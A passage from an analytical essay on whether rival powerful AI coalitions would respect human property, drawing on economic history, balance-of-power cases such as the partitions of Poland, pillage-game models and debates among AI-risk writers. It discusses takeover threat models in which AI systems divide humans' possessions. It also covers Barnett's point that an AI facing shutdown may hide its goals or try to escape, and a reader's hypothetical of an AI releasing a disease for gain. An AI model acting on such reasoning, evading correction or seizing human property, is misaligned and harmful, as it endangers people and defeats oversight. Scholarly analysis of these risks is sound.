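In the 1810s, Massachusetts began to tax bank capital to keep new banks out and so protect those in which the state owned shares. But North and colleagues report that the state soon found it was earning more from the tax than from its dividends, so every new bank would add to its revenue. It sold its shares and let new banks open freely. By the early 1830s, the tax brought in more than half of the state's revenue, and Massachusetts had more banks and more bank capital than any other state. Several of its neighbours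 copied the system.

Party rivalry played a larger part in New York. Martin Van Buren's political organisation, the Albany Regency, had used bank charters to reward its supporters. After the opposing Whigs won the state assembly in 1837, New York passed a law in 1838 that let anyone who met stated conditions open a bank. Its 1846 constitution required the legislature to use general incorporation laws, which set the same conditions for all applicants, wherever such laws would suffice.

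The legal historian Willard Hurst thought that these laws changed little, because legislatures were already giving charters to everyone who asked. North and colleagues think he goes too far, though they agree that many charters had become standard by 1840. They emphasize that the change was easy because the corporation already existed. Inventing it from nothing would have been enormously difficult, but opening it to others mainly meant granting more charters.

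The newcomers brought capital, taxes and business to people who were already rich, and votes to the party that let them in. A general law also benefited politicians, whatever the newcomers brought, because it stopped the next majority from granting charters to its friends and refusing them to its opponents. An applicant whom no faction cared about could get a charter because the factions had given up choosing among applicants. But the law covered only a certain class of people, which excluded enslaved people in the same country.

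### Revolution, divided elites and the need for soldiers

Other scholars explain the widening of rights by pressure from below. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their 2006 book on democracy and dictatorship, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that many nondemocratic countries become democratic because elites facing revolution need to make a promise that people will believe. The poor can organise a revolt only at certain moments. The rich could offer them higher wages or lower taxes, but could reverse these concessions once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote lets them defend the concessions later. Earl Grey, the prime minister whose government passed Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said that he was reforming to prevent revolution.

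In this account, elites extended rights to outsiders in exchange for an end to the threat of revolt, which made sense only if a revolt could do damage. Wallis and North object that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single actor with a single interest, when elites spend much of their time fighting each other. But even if elites usually feared each other more, they could still have feared a revolt in a particular year.

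In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that most of an elite may want more voters even without a threat from below, because a small electorate encourages politicians to buy support with favours. Suppose a town has 100 voters and 100 to spend. A politician can win by dividing the money among 51 voters, who get nearly 2 each. Sewers would be worth 1.5 to everyone, but a rival who offered sewers instead would lose those 51 votes. A voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the 51 can expect 1 on average from the favours, so he would rather have the sewers.

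If 1,000 people can vote, favours for a bare majority come to only about 0.2 each, so the politician who offers sewers wins and the original voters are better off. These figures are illustrative, but Lizzeri and Persico apply the argument to nineteenth-century Britain, where towns came to spend heavily on public health. The outsiders supplied votes, and their numbers alone made favours too expensive, so they did not have to be rich, organised or dangerous.

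Elites have also extended rights to outsiders because they needed their military service or money. North and colleagues mention Greek hoplites, citizen infantry whose fighting strengthened their claim to take part in politics. In 1918, after four years of mass warfare, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those 19 or older who had served in the war. English kings called representatives of the towns to Parliament largely because they wanted to tax the towns.

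A single reform may have had several of these causes, and the evidence does not always separate them. North and colleagues present their history as an illustration rather than a conclusive test. Wallis also concedes that we learn little from the claim that elites accept impersonal rules when doing so is in their interest. Without an independent way to tell when such rules will be in their interest, the theory can explain a reform afterwards but is a poor guide to what A, B and C would do.

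Hazel Gray makes a broader criticism in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development* (2016). She agrees that conflict, power and organisations belong at the centre of the subject, but argues that North and colleagues still measure real societies against an ideal of competitive markets without rents and reduce history to individuals maximising their own gains. She also faults them for ignoring how the control of violence may affect people's capabilities, rights and freedom. This omission is serious if we want to know about bystanders, because a natural state can stop its lords from fighting even while the peace among them rests on other people's servitude.

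### Nobles and serfs in Poland-Lithuania

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, which lasted from 1569 until its neighbours finished dividing it up in 1795, was such a state. Its nobles, usually estimated at 6 to 10 percent of the population, had some of the strongest protections in Europe. Polish kings had promised in the 1430s not to imprison propertied nobles without a court judgment, and from 1505 they could not make new laws without parliament's consent. From 1573, the nobles elected each king, who swore to articles under which they no longer owed him obedience if he broke his oath. By the mid-1600s, a single deputy could block parliament's decisions. All nobles were legally equal, whether they owned whole districts or a few fields.

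The nobles used the same parliament to restrict the peasants. A Polish statute of 1496 let only one peasant a year leave each village. In 1518 the king stopped hearing complaints by peasants against private lords. A law of 1520 required serfs to work at least one day a week for their lord without pay, and lords later demanded several days. Lords kept the power to put serfs to death until 1768.

An elite with an elected king and a very strong system of vetoes did not extend its protections to the people beneath it for more than two centuries. These checks on the king made things worse for serfs in one respect, because they also left nobles free to rule their estates without royal interference.

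The serfs grew the grain that nobles shipped down the Vistula to Gdańsk and sold abroad, and the nobles had a reason to bind them to the land because their labour was valuable. Outsiders can therefore supply a great deal and still get no rights in return, if others can take what they supply by force. The serfs did better where they could withhold their labour. Landowners who wanted to settle empty land in Ukraine offered newcomers years without dues, and serfs ran away to accept.

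North and colleagues could reply that the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth never met their doorstep conditions. It had the rule of law for elites, at least on paper, but great landowners kept private armies, and nobles could lawfully form armed leagues against the king. This is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help the teacher, because A, B and C would also have private armies, which makes their world more like Poland-Lithuania than Massachusetts.

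Poland's peasants were offered more when someone needed their support. The constitution of 1791 promised them the protection of the law but left serfdom in place. Three years later, Tadeusz Kościuszko led a rising against Russia and wanted peasants to fight in it. He proclaimed their personal freedom and cut the labour they owed, but the rising failed within months and his promises had little effect. In 1863, Polish rebels against Russian rule sought the peasants' support by promising them the land they farmed. The tsar's government competed for that support with a similar grant in 1864, partly to turn the peasants against the nobles.

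### If outsiders supply nothing

Most of these mechanisms would not protect the teacher, who has nothing to supply. Elites have sometimes protected people out of conscience, as many British opponents of slavery did. AI systems might do the same, but that protection would come from goodwill rather than as a byproduct of the balance of power among them.

Peace among the powerful would still help the teacher somewhat. North and colleagues think that everyone, including people with no rights in a natural state, gains when that state reduces violence. If A, B and C avoid a war, no stray missile destroys her house. But their peace does not stop A from demolishing the house to build its substation, and may make that easier to do.

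The argument about votes could still apply in an unusual case. Suppose the coalitions made joint decisions by voting, and each feared the other two would strike a private deal at its expense. They might give votes to many humans so that buying a majority became too expensive. The humans would need no wealth or weapons, but their votes would count only while the coalitions respected the results. The coalitions could get the same benefit by giving votes to many independent AI systems instead.

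A stronger possibility comes from the New York banking law. Coalition A might support a rule that protects every registered owner because it does not trust anyone with the power to decide which owners count. If B and C could strike the teacher off the register today, they might strike off one of A's subsidiaries tomorrow. The rule would then protect her even if she supplied nothing. This depends on whether the coalitions could exclude humans without giving anyone a power they feared. The Polish nobles limited equality to people of noble birth, and for centuries they did not worry that they might be treated like serfs themselves. AI systems might not need rules that include humans if they could draw an equally clear line, such as "no owner who is a human being", and trust one another not to move it.

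## When do rival powers guard a bystander, and when do they divide its possessions?

Suppose the coalitions do adopt a rule that covers the teacher. Under premise 4, the others punish any coalition that breaks it at her expense. We can use simple arithmetic to get a rough idea of when they would want to.

Suppose there are only two powers, A and B, and each holds 50 units of whatever makes an actor powerful, such as land, factories and computers. A bystander owns another 10 but cannot use them to fight. If A takes all 10, it leads B by 60 to 50 and may soon be able to defeat it. B therefore has a reason to stop A, whether or not it cares about the bystander. But if A and B take 5 each, the bystander loses everything, while A and B both become richer and neither is in more danger than before, because they are still equal at 55 each.

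B's motive for stopping A also depends on how much A takes at once. If B would lose 1 unit by intervening, it may well accept that loss to keep A from gaining 10, but not to keep A from gaining 0.1. A could then take the whole 10 in a hundred steps of 0.1, each far larger than one teacher's house. B would do better to respond to the series of steps than to each one separately, if it sees early enough where they are leading.

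### What can stop the split

Some possessions lose their value when divided. Half a harbour may be useless, for example. If A took a whole harbour worth 10, it would lead B by 60 to 50, but it could then give B 5 units of something else, which would again leave them at 55 each. An indivisible possession therefore protects its owner only if A has nothing suitable to offer B in exchange. It protects her even less when many others own something similar, because A can take the teacher's house while B takes the one next door.

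Distrust can also prevent a division, because A and B have to agree on what each share is worth and each has to believe that the other will stop at the agreed line. But distrust can hurt the bystander too. Suppose that seizing land uses up 6 units of each participating rival's resources. If both seize land, they end up with 49 each, so both would prefer to leave the bystander alone. If only A does, A has 54 and B has 50. Each may then move early for fear that the other will, and the bystander loses its land in a race that neither rival wanted.

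A third rival makes a division harder, but it can be persuaded to agree with a share, as the second was. If C also holds 50 and gets nothing, it falls behind both of the others, so it will object or demand a share. Dividing the 10 equally gives three rivals about 3.3 each and ten rivals 1 each. As the number of rivals grows, each gains less from the division and must reach agreement with more parties.

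Seizure may also use up more resources than it brings in. Mountains and the prospect of governing a hostile population protected some small peoples in this way. If the bystander itself makes seizure less worthwhile, by fighting or by burning the harvest, it has leverage and its safety no longer depends on the rivalry. The teacher could do almost nothing to make clearing her land less worthwhile for the machines.

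### When a small actor can tip the balance

The bystander in this example has no strength to lend to either side, but many weak parties in history had some, and a little can be enough to decide which side wins. Suppose three actors have strengths of 50, 49 and 1, and a side needs more than half of the total to win. The strongest actor cannot win alone, but it can win with either of the others. The actor with 1 is therefore pivotal, meaning that its support can turn a losing side into a winning one. It has as much to offer the strongest actor as the actor with 49 does.

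If four actors have strengths of 40, 35, 24 and 1, the smallest is never pivotal. Any two of the others have a majority without it, and none of them can reach a majority with its help alone.

A pivotal actor can ask for something in return for its support, such as a guarantee of its land. This leverage makes it more than a bystander, so its safety is not byproduct protection. That safety is also not very secure, because if the strongest of the first three grows from 50 to 51 at the expense of the second, it can win alone and no longer needs the smallest.

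At the original shares of 36, 33 and 31, any two of the coalitions A, B and C outweigh the third. To become pivotal by joining A, humans would need more than 28 units of strength, so that together they exceeded the 64 units B and C have.

### Games of pillage

Economists and political scientists have studied games in which the strong can take from the weak. Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, imagined a world without law where any coalition can rob a weaker one, always succeeds, and loses nothing by doing so. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, explain that a change in who owns what goes through if the people who gain from it are together more powerful than the people who lose. Anyone who neither gains nor loses stands aside.

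If wealth is the only source of power, just two kinds of outcome are then safe from any further change. Either one actor owns everything, or two own half each. The proof is short. Each owner must be at least as strong as all the others combined, or they could rob it. With three owners holding a, b and c, this requires

a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2c, so the third owner has nothing. In the example with 50, 50 and 10, the two rivals together outweigh the bystander by 100 to 10, and once they split its property, nobody can overturn the result.

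This rule would also let A take all 10, because B loses nothing at that moment. But B would be foolish to stand aside, since A could then use its 60 to take B's 50. Jordan therefore looked for what game theorists call a stable set, a group of wealth divisions in which none can overturn another, and at least one can overturn any division outside the group. He showed that a stable set can represent the divisions farsighted actors would leave alone, and he interpreted it as a balance of power that arises from the game itself.

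Whether foresight saves a small owner depends on what players who stand aside can block. In the game in *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2001), a coalition must hold more than half of all the wealth before it can take anything. Divisions that give one player exactly half can last. Suppose four players hold 50, 30, 19 and 1. If the richest gained even the 1, it could go on to take everything, so the two middle players cannot allow that. They might like to divide the 1 between themselves, but they hold only 49 together, so the smallest player keeps what it has.

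Under the rule in the 2006 paper, the same small owner is in danger. The two middle players need only outweigh the small owner, and the richest player can let them take its 1 unit without losing its own half. The coalitions are more like the 2006 game, because A can clear the teacher's land without first assembling a majority. If the coalitions kept to an agreement that required everyone's consent, their situation would be closer to the 2001 game.

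Kerber and colleagues also let actors have some strength that nobody can take from them. An even split between two actors is then safe only if nobody else has any such strength. Suppose A and B hold 55 each, and the person they robbed still has a strength of 1, perhaps because he can fight. Either rival could now beat the other by recruiting him, so he still matters politically. If the teacher had lost all her possessions and had no such strength, neither coalition would gain by recruiting her.

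A promise to pay her afterwards would not help much. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* considers a redistribution of land that would raise total output but might leave the original owners too weak to insist on compensation. In the game, the owners would therefore block it. The teacher could not block the substation, and she would be in no better position to demand payment once A had built it.

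### How far the fear of being next extends

Some models are more encouraging for the weaker members of a balance. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) assume that states want a divisible resource that they also use to fight, and that nobody enforces their agreements. They find at least one such world in which a balance of power secures the sovereignty of every state. They treat this world as an idealization, comparing it to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

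A balance of power can also preserve a state's sovereignty without protecting its possessions. In their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish system stability, where no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, where wealth and power shift among states only because some economies grow faster than others. System stability alone doesn't prevent a state from losing provinces. Similarly, the teacher might stay alive and free under a balance that allowed A to take her house.

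*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) summarises a result by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin that comes closest to the reasoning behind premise 4. Three members of a junta share power, the stronger side always wins a fight, and no member is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then face the stronger alone, so it refuses to take part and all three members are safe. For example, if A, B and C hold shares of 36, 33 and 31, B will not join A against C, and C will not join either of the others.

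A balance of power can protect even a very small member of a junta. If the members' strengths are 20, 11, 7 and 3, the middle two have only 18 between them, so they need the smallest to hold off the strongest. If any of the three weaker members disappeared, the strongest would dominate the rest. But A, B and C don't need the teacher to hold off one another. If they divide her property in proportion to their strength, none of them becomes more exposed to the others, so they don't have the fear that leads a junta's members to protect one another.

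Polborn and Polborn then drop the assumption that the stronger side always wins, and find that most three-way balances become unstable. The more equal the three are, the easier it is for two of them to gain by attacking the third. If each side's chance of winning depends on the square of its strength, one of the cases their formula covers, B and C together would defeat A about 76 percent of the time, and B would then defeat C about 53 percent of the time. So B has about a 40 percent chance of ending up with everything, compared with its 33 percent share in peace. C has about a 36 percent chance, compared with 31 percent. Both gain on average by attacking, even though each knows that the partnership will end in a fight.

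This probably exaggerates the danger, because fighting destroys nothing in the model, whereas A, B and C could wreck much of what they were fighting over. Wagner analyzed a different game in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) and found that systems of two to five actors can be stable, and that systems of three are in one sense the most stable. The models differ on how long rivals can coexist, and none includes anyone quite like the teacher, who has property but no strength. In the models, either wealth brings strength or strength is all that matters.

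Potential guardians can also fail to act when acting would be in their interest. Polborn and Polborn mention the Roman triumvirate of Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus. Octavian removed Lepidus, the weakest, in 36 BC, and Antony did not intervene. According to Plutarch, Antony later complained that Octavian had kept Lepidus's army, territory and revenues instead of sharing them with him. Octavian later defeated Antony too.

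### The Haudenosaunee between Britain and France

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now upstate New York. They lived between New France and the English colonies, across routes that armies and fur traders needed. The English counted 1,230 Haudenosaunee warriors in 1698, fewer than half as many as in 1689. In 1701 the confederacy made peace with the French at Montreal and renewed its ties with the English at Albany. It stayed out of the wars between the two empires for most of the next half century.

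Britain and France each gave the Iroquois presents to win them over, because each feared that they would join the other. The Iroquois used this fear skilfully. In 1753, the Mohawk leader Hendrick Theyanoguin told the governor of New York that the alliance with the British was broken, partly because colonists had cheated his people out of land. London told the colonies to repair relations, which led to the Albany Congress of 1754.

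The Haudenosaunee were therefore much closer to the pivotal actor with 1 unit than to the teacher. They supplied warriors, furs, information and safe passage, which they could offer to either Britain or France, so their safety did not depend only on the two powers' dislike of each other.

The Haudenosaunee's position weakened when Britain defeated France. In 1759, nearly a thousand Haudenosaunee warriors helped the British capture Fort Niagara, and France gave up Canada in the treaty of 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back on presents and gunpowder. With the French gone, he saw little reason to go on giving gifts to keep goodwill.

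Native peoples could still resist British policy. In 1763, many nations around the Great Lakes and some of the Seneca went to war against the British, which hastened a royal order forbidding settlement west of the Appalachians. But this protection came from their own ability to fight. The Haudenosaunee had no second empire to turn to until the American Revolution gave them another pair of rivals to deal with. The Revolution divided their confederacy, and in 1783 Britain ceded its claims to their country to the United States in a treaty that did not mention the Haudenosaunee.

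The Haudenosaunee had been pivotal between two empires, but this did not make them careful to protect weaker neighbours. At Fort Stanwix in 1768, they themselves sold Britain a large area south of the Ohio River that the Shawnee and others used for hunting. The Shawnee did not agree to the sale and received none of the payment.

### The partitions of Poland

Poland-Lithuania was a large country with little military strength. A settlement in 1717 capped its army at 24,000 men, and in 1720 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the elections and vetoes that kept its government weak. For the next half century, it was a buffer between its neighbours' armies and a client state of Russia. Its neighbours preferred this arrangement to letting a rival annex the whole country.

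The first partition of Poland arose from a dispute over Ottoman territory. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared Russian control along the lower Danube. Frederick II of Prussia, Russia's ally, did not want to be drawn into a war with Austria, so he promoted a settlement in which Russia would moderate its demands on the Ottomans and all three powers would take land from Poland.

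In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took almost a third of Poland's territory and more than a third of its people. Russia took the largest area and Austria the most people, while Prussia took a smaller strip that joined its eastern and western lands and gave it a hold on the grain trade down the Vistula. Because each power got something it valued, they could agree without equal shares. Maria Theresa of Austria doubted that the partition was just, but took part because Russia and Prussia would otherwise have gained without her.

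This agreement helped prevent a war among the three powers. It counts as a success under a balance-of-power theory, even though Poland lost territory.

In 1790, Prussia expected to fight Austria and wanted Polish support, so it signed a defensive alliance with what was left of Poland. Within months it had settled its differences with Austria and needed the Poles much less. When Russia invaded Poland in 1792, Prussia refused to help the Poles, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition, taking Gdańsk, Toruń and Poznań. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the remainder in 1795, after Kościuszko's uprising had failed.

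Over the three partitions of Poland, Russia took about 62 percent of the land and 45 percent of the people. Austria took about 18 percent of the land and 32 percent of the people, and Prussia about 20 and 23 percent. In 1797 the three powers agreed in a secret article never to revive the name of the Polish kingdom.

Many Polish landowners kept their estates and serfs after the state ended, because the new rulers needed local elites to help them govern. This is some evidence that private claims can outlast the state that recognised them, but the claims that lasted best again belonged to people who could supply something the rulers needed.

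### Belgium's guaranteed neutrality

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830. In the months that followed, French diplomats floated a plan to divide it among France, Prussia and the Netherlands, with Antwerp under British protection. Britain refused because it did not want France to gain a stronger position on the coast facing England. In 1839 Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia instead guaranteed Belgium's independence and permanent neutrality.

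Belgium was valuable to its guarantors as a barrier as long as no rival controlled it. That gave Britain in particular a reason to protect Belgium even when Belgium had done it no favours. Belgium had an army and fortresses, so it was not powerless, but its case is closer to byproduct protection than that of the Haudenosaunee.

The guarantee of Belgian neutrality came under strain in the 1860s. In 1866 the French ambassador in Berlin gave Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, a draft treaty under which Prussia would help France acquire Belgium and France would accept a wider union of German states. Bismarck kept the document and had *The Times* publish it in July 1870, as France and Prussia went to war. Britain then signed separate treaties with both countries, promising each that it would help defend Belgian neutrality if the other violated it, and neither country invaded Belgium.

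Of the three cases, this one gives premise 4 the best historical support. Britain, an outside power with no territorial claim, announced in advance that it would punish whichever rival attacked the weak party, so each rival knew that an attack would add Britain to its enemies. The rivals had also failed to agree on a division.

In August 1914, Germany invaded Belgium anyway. It planned to march rapidly through the country and defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise. German leaders knew that Britain might enter the war but hoped to win before British forces could do much. Britain declared war, citing the treaty of 1839, though it also had strategic reasons to keep Germany from defeating France. German troops killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months of the invasion, and Germany occupied most of the country for four years. Belgium recovered its independence in 1918,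 when Britain, France and their allies defeated Germany.

Other guarantors did punish the breach, as premise 4 requires, but the threat of punishment did not prevent it. A coalition that expected a quick victory might also risk punishment to seize human property. If B and C responded by going to war with A, the teacher might lose her house in the fighting.

### Buffer states since 1816

Three cases can't show how often rivals protect the weak parties between them. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal examined the question systematically in *State Death in the International System* (2004). A reviewer of her later book, *State Death*, wrote that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

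State death here means that a state formally loses control of its foreign policy. Fazal used event history analysis, a statistical method that follows cases over time to estimate what raises or lowers the risk of an event. She focused mainly on buffer states, which lie between two rivals. She accounted for each state's power and alliances, and for changes in world politics after 1945.

Fazal found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states. She argues that each rival fears the other will conquer the buffer, gaining strength and a better position. Both might prefer to leave it independent, but neither can credibly promise to do so. This is the scramble in the example where seizing land uses up 6 units. She also found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival, which suggests that weakness alone does not explain why being located between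 rivals put states at risk.

In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) challenged the emphasis on buffers. They argued that territorial disputes raise the stakes of a conflict, and found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death. If rivals tend to have territorial disputes with the states between them, those disputes might be the real cause of buffer states' deaths.

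Douglas Lemke tested both explanations in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025). His data go back to 1810 and, as Gleditsch notes in a short account of the book, include groups that hold territory without international recognition, such as Somaliland. Lemke found strong support for the claim about buffers and none for the claim that territorial disagreements explain both buffer status and state death. He also found that buffer states are more likely to lose wars, which explains part of the danger.

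Unrecognised territories more broadly also provide evidence that rivalry can help a weak party. *International influences on the survival of territorial nonstate actors* finds that groups in the developing world that control land inside another state are less likely to be reabsorbed if that state has rivals abroad. The likely reason is that the group's survival is useful to a rival, which benefits from the state's internal troubles and may be unable to annex the territory itself.

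None of this directly tests byproduct protection for individuals, since people can keep or lose their houses whether or not their state survives. Buffer states also had governments and usually armies, which the teacher does not. But buffer states were not unusually safe, as they should have been if rivalry reliably protected whoever lay between the rivals.

More hopefully, Fazal also found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. In her book, she connects this with a norm against conquest, and warns that such deaths could become common again if a change in power or preferences weakened the norm. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States expelled the Iraqi army within seven months. Kuwait's oil gave other countries a reason to intervene, but many much poorer states have survived too.

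The balance between the United States and the Soviet Union cannot fully explain the decline of conquest, because conquest did not become common again when the Soviet Union collapsed. Nuclear weapons, the lower profits of conquest and American policy may all have contributed. A similar norm against conquest among AI systems could protect humans, but it would need backing from powerful systems that wanted to uphold it, for whatever reason, and having several powerful systems would not guarantee that backing.

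### One winner or an agreement

The Haudenosaunee lost much of their bargaining power because Britain defeated France, while Poland lost its territory because three rivals agreed to divide it. These two kinds of loss require different conditions, and measures that prevent one may encourage the other.

A rival's relative strength usually has to grow before it can win outright, so B and C can watch A's factories, weapons and computing power and combine against it while they still have time. Poland's neighbours, by contrast, could divide it without upsetting the balance among themselves, because they chose their shares to preserve that balance. Similarly, someone who measured only the relative strength of A, B and C would see nothing alarming before they divided human property. Premise 4 could therefore fail while premise 1 remained true.

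If A, B and C trust each other more, war becomes less likely, and so does a victory by one of them, but they also find it easier to agree on how to divide what humans own. Distrust doesn't reliably protect humans either, because even bitter enemies can make a short-lived bargain. Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed in August 1939 to divide Poland, and both had invaded within a month. Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later, but by then the two had destroyed the Polish state. They needed very little trust to make their agreement, though AI systems might find such agreements easier or harder to make than governments do.

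A bystander may also find it harder to recover its possessions when every rival has taken a share. Britain and France had no share in Germany's seizure of Belgium, and restoring it was one of their war aims. After 1795, all three of Poland's powerful neighbours held Polish land, so each had a reason to resist its return. Poland became independent again in 1918, after the First World War had brought down all three empires. Similarly, B and C might still want to make A return the teacher's house if A alone had taken it, but if each of the three had taken a house on her street, returning hers would call their own gains into question.

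## Would AI systems that need property rights have to honour those of humans?

Under premise 3, the coalitions' property rule has to cover the teacher. Some writers think it would have to, because robbing humans would make AI systems' own property less secure.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that once robots far surpass humans, humans should mostly care whether the robots are law-abiding enough to respect their property. He thought that two dozen experts at a workshop he had just attended, who mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, had missed this larger point. He compared humans in that future to someone choosing a country to retire to. She has few skills to offer, and she looks for people she likes, low prices and safety from theft, without studying how the locals answer surveys about their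 values. If the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, Hanson expected humans' "retirement income" to support them comfortably.

He did not explain why the robots would keep using the same law for themselves and humans. Countries often have different laws for citizens and foreigners. In Thailand, for example, landowners who are citizens have secure titles, but a foreigner who retires there generally cannot own the land under his house, although the law protects his car and savings.

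### Why an AI system might fear being next

Guive Assadi tries to supply the missing reason in his AXRP interview, starting with what property does. People know who owns which house, so nobody has to go from door to door each evening looking for an empty one, and a restaurant owner has a reason to clean the floors because she keeps the profit. He expects AI systems that work, trade and invest to need property for the same purposes.

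His evidence for the harm done by losing it is War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories in Russia. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. There was also a civil war at the time, so it is hard to say how much of this the confiscations caused. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who grew the grain and ran the factories, who then had less reason to do either. Taking property from humans who lived on their investments would not reduce output in this way, because they would not be working.

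So the argument depends on how a theft from humans would affect everyone else. Assadi uses the example of Alaska, where everything apart from federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. They don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly, he thinks, because owners everywhere would wonder who was next. People who fear confiscation stop working and investing, so even owners who weren't robbed would find less to buy.

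Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans. Alaskans could do some damage in a war, and a Californian who saw them robbed could easily picture himself in their place, while an AI system that saw humans robbed might not.

Alaska's history supports the objection. In 1951 the federal government sold timber from land that the Tee-Hit-Ton, a Tlingit clan, had occupied since long before the United States bought Alaska. The Supreme Court ruled in 1955 that the government owed them nothing, because Congress had never recognised their occupancy as ownership. There is little sign that other American landowners, whose titles were recognised, then began to doubt their deeds. Alaska Natives won a settlement of about 44 million acres and almost a billion dollars in 1971, but by then their unresolved claims were holding up an oil pipeline.

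AI systems might have a better reason than American landowners to put themselves in the victim's place, because they could expect to become obsolete. Assadi imagines an economy in which weak, middling and strong AI systems divide all the work between them and humans do none. If the stronger systems take humans' property because humans are useless, the weak ones will notice that they too will be useless one day, while still owning what they have earned. The stronger systems face the same prospect as long as better ones keep appearing. Assadi compares them to people who plan to retire, who would not want a rule that those who don't work don't eat.

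Some AI systems might never expect better ones to replace them. Suppose they do 60 percent of the work and lesser systems do the rest. Assadi suggested that the lesser systems might strike or demand higher wages if they saw the best systems rob humans, and the best systems could then lose more than they gained. Filan pointed out that the best systems could instead destroy the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the lesser systems could wreck their own data centre first. He also thought an economy might always need small, cheap models for simple work, so whoever destroyed one set would have to build another. Both agreed that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to protect computers from sabotage.

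A small calculation shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose humans own 10 percent of the world's wealth and A, B and C own 30 percent each. If the coalitions divide the humans' share equally, each ends up with 33.3 percent. Suppose the theft also gives each of them an extra chance d of losing everything later. On average, each can then expect to keep

(1 − d) × 33.3 percent,

which is less than the original 30 once d is above 10 percent. If humans own only 1 percent, the theft stops paying once d is above 1 percent. The break-even point always equals the humans' share, provided the coalitions care only about how much they can expect to own. So a slight fear could protect people who own little, but only an enormous one could protect people who own nearly everything, as humans do now.

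Assadi also argues that an AI system would give up very little by not using human bodies as raw material, because most of the matter that humans control is outside their bodies. On this reasoning, the teacher's life would be safer than her land.

### Bringing AI systems under the same law

Fear of being next can protect humans only if AI systems own things under the same law that protects humans. Assadi therefore wants to give them property rights while they are still becoming part of the human economy. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett recommends something similar for the near future, when some AI systems may have goals of their own but could not yet take over the world. Humans could shut down or alter such a system at any time, so it has a reason to hide its goals or try to escape. Like Assadi, Barnett uses the example of an AI that wants only paperclips, but Barnett's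 is about as capable as a person. If this AI could own things, theft or fraud would be a poor choice, because the AI would risk being imprisoned or deactivated.

A reader objected that this AI would do better still if it could both own property and start a pandemic. In the reader's example, the AI would double its wealth if the humans on the other side of a contract fell ill and died, and it would have a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught cost it everything, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational rivals go to war when bargaining fails. The reader answered that a bargain here would be extortion, with humans paying the AI not to release the disease, and that the AI could ask for more five minutes later.

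Barnett limits his paperclip example to an AI of roughly human ability, which human police could hope to catch. In the teacher's world, only B and C could catch A, and they would first have to regard what A did to her as a crime.

### Would other AI systems see a thief?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AI systems that needed property rights would not have to honour those of humans. The *If Anyone Builds It* website argues that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not think he was a thief. Likewise, an AI system could break its word to humans and keep it with other AI systems without contradicting itself or losing their trust. The website adds that all the AI systems would prefer this to acting as if humans, who are slow by comparison, owned almost everything on Earth.

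AI systems could agree to respect one another's property without including humans in the agreement. Countries gain from international law because following it is often better for them than war, and AI systems could have equally good reasons to recognise one another's holdings. If the agreement left humans out, their title deeds would only show what they had owned under an earlier legal system.

The website also describes a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice's decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody would expect this arrangement to last, even though they couldn't predict when it would end. The calculation above gives the same result. If the mice owned 90 percent of the city, fear for their own property would restrain the humans only if robbing the mice raised their risk of losing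 everything by 90 percentage points. If the mice owned a single barn, a much smaller risk would be enough. But the humans would have to believe there was some risk, and people who rob mice don't usually expect anyone to take their own property in response.

### Ants, pigs and conquered peoples

Assadi thinks that comparing humans to animals is misleading. He says people don't trade with ants because they can't make an ant understand an offer. If they could, they might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes, an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace. Humans can understand offers and ownership, so he prefers to compare them to a man who sells ice cream on a beach and may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software. Amazon does not take the man's property. The man deals with the world at the level he can understand, and he and Amazon both started out in the same legal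 system.

This shows that property can be secure across a very large gap in sophistication. But the ice cream seller also lives under a government stronger than Amazon, and people run Amazon. Either fact might explain his safety better than Amazon's fear that its own property would be taken next.

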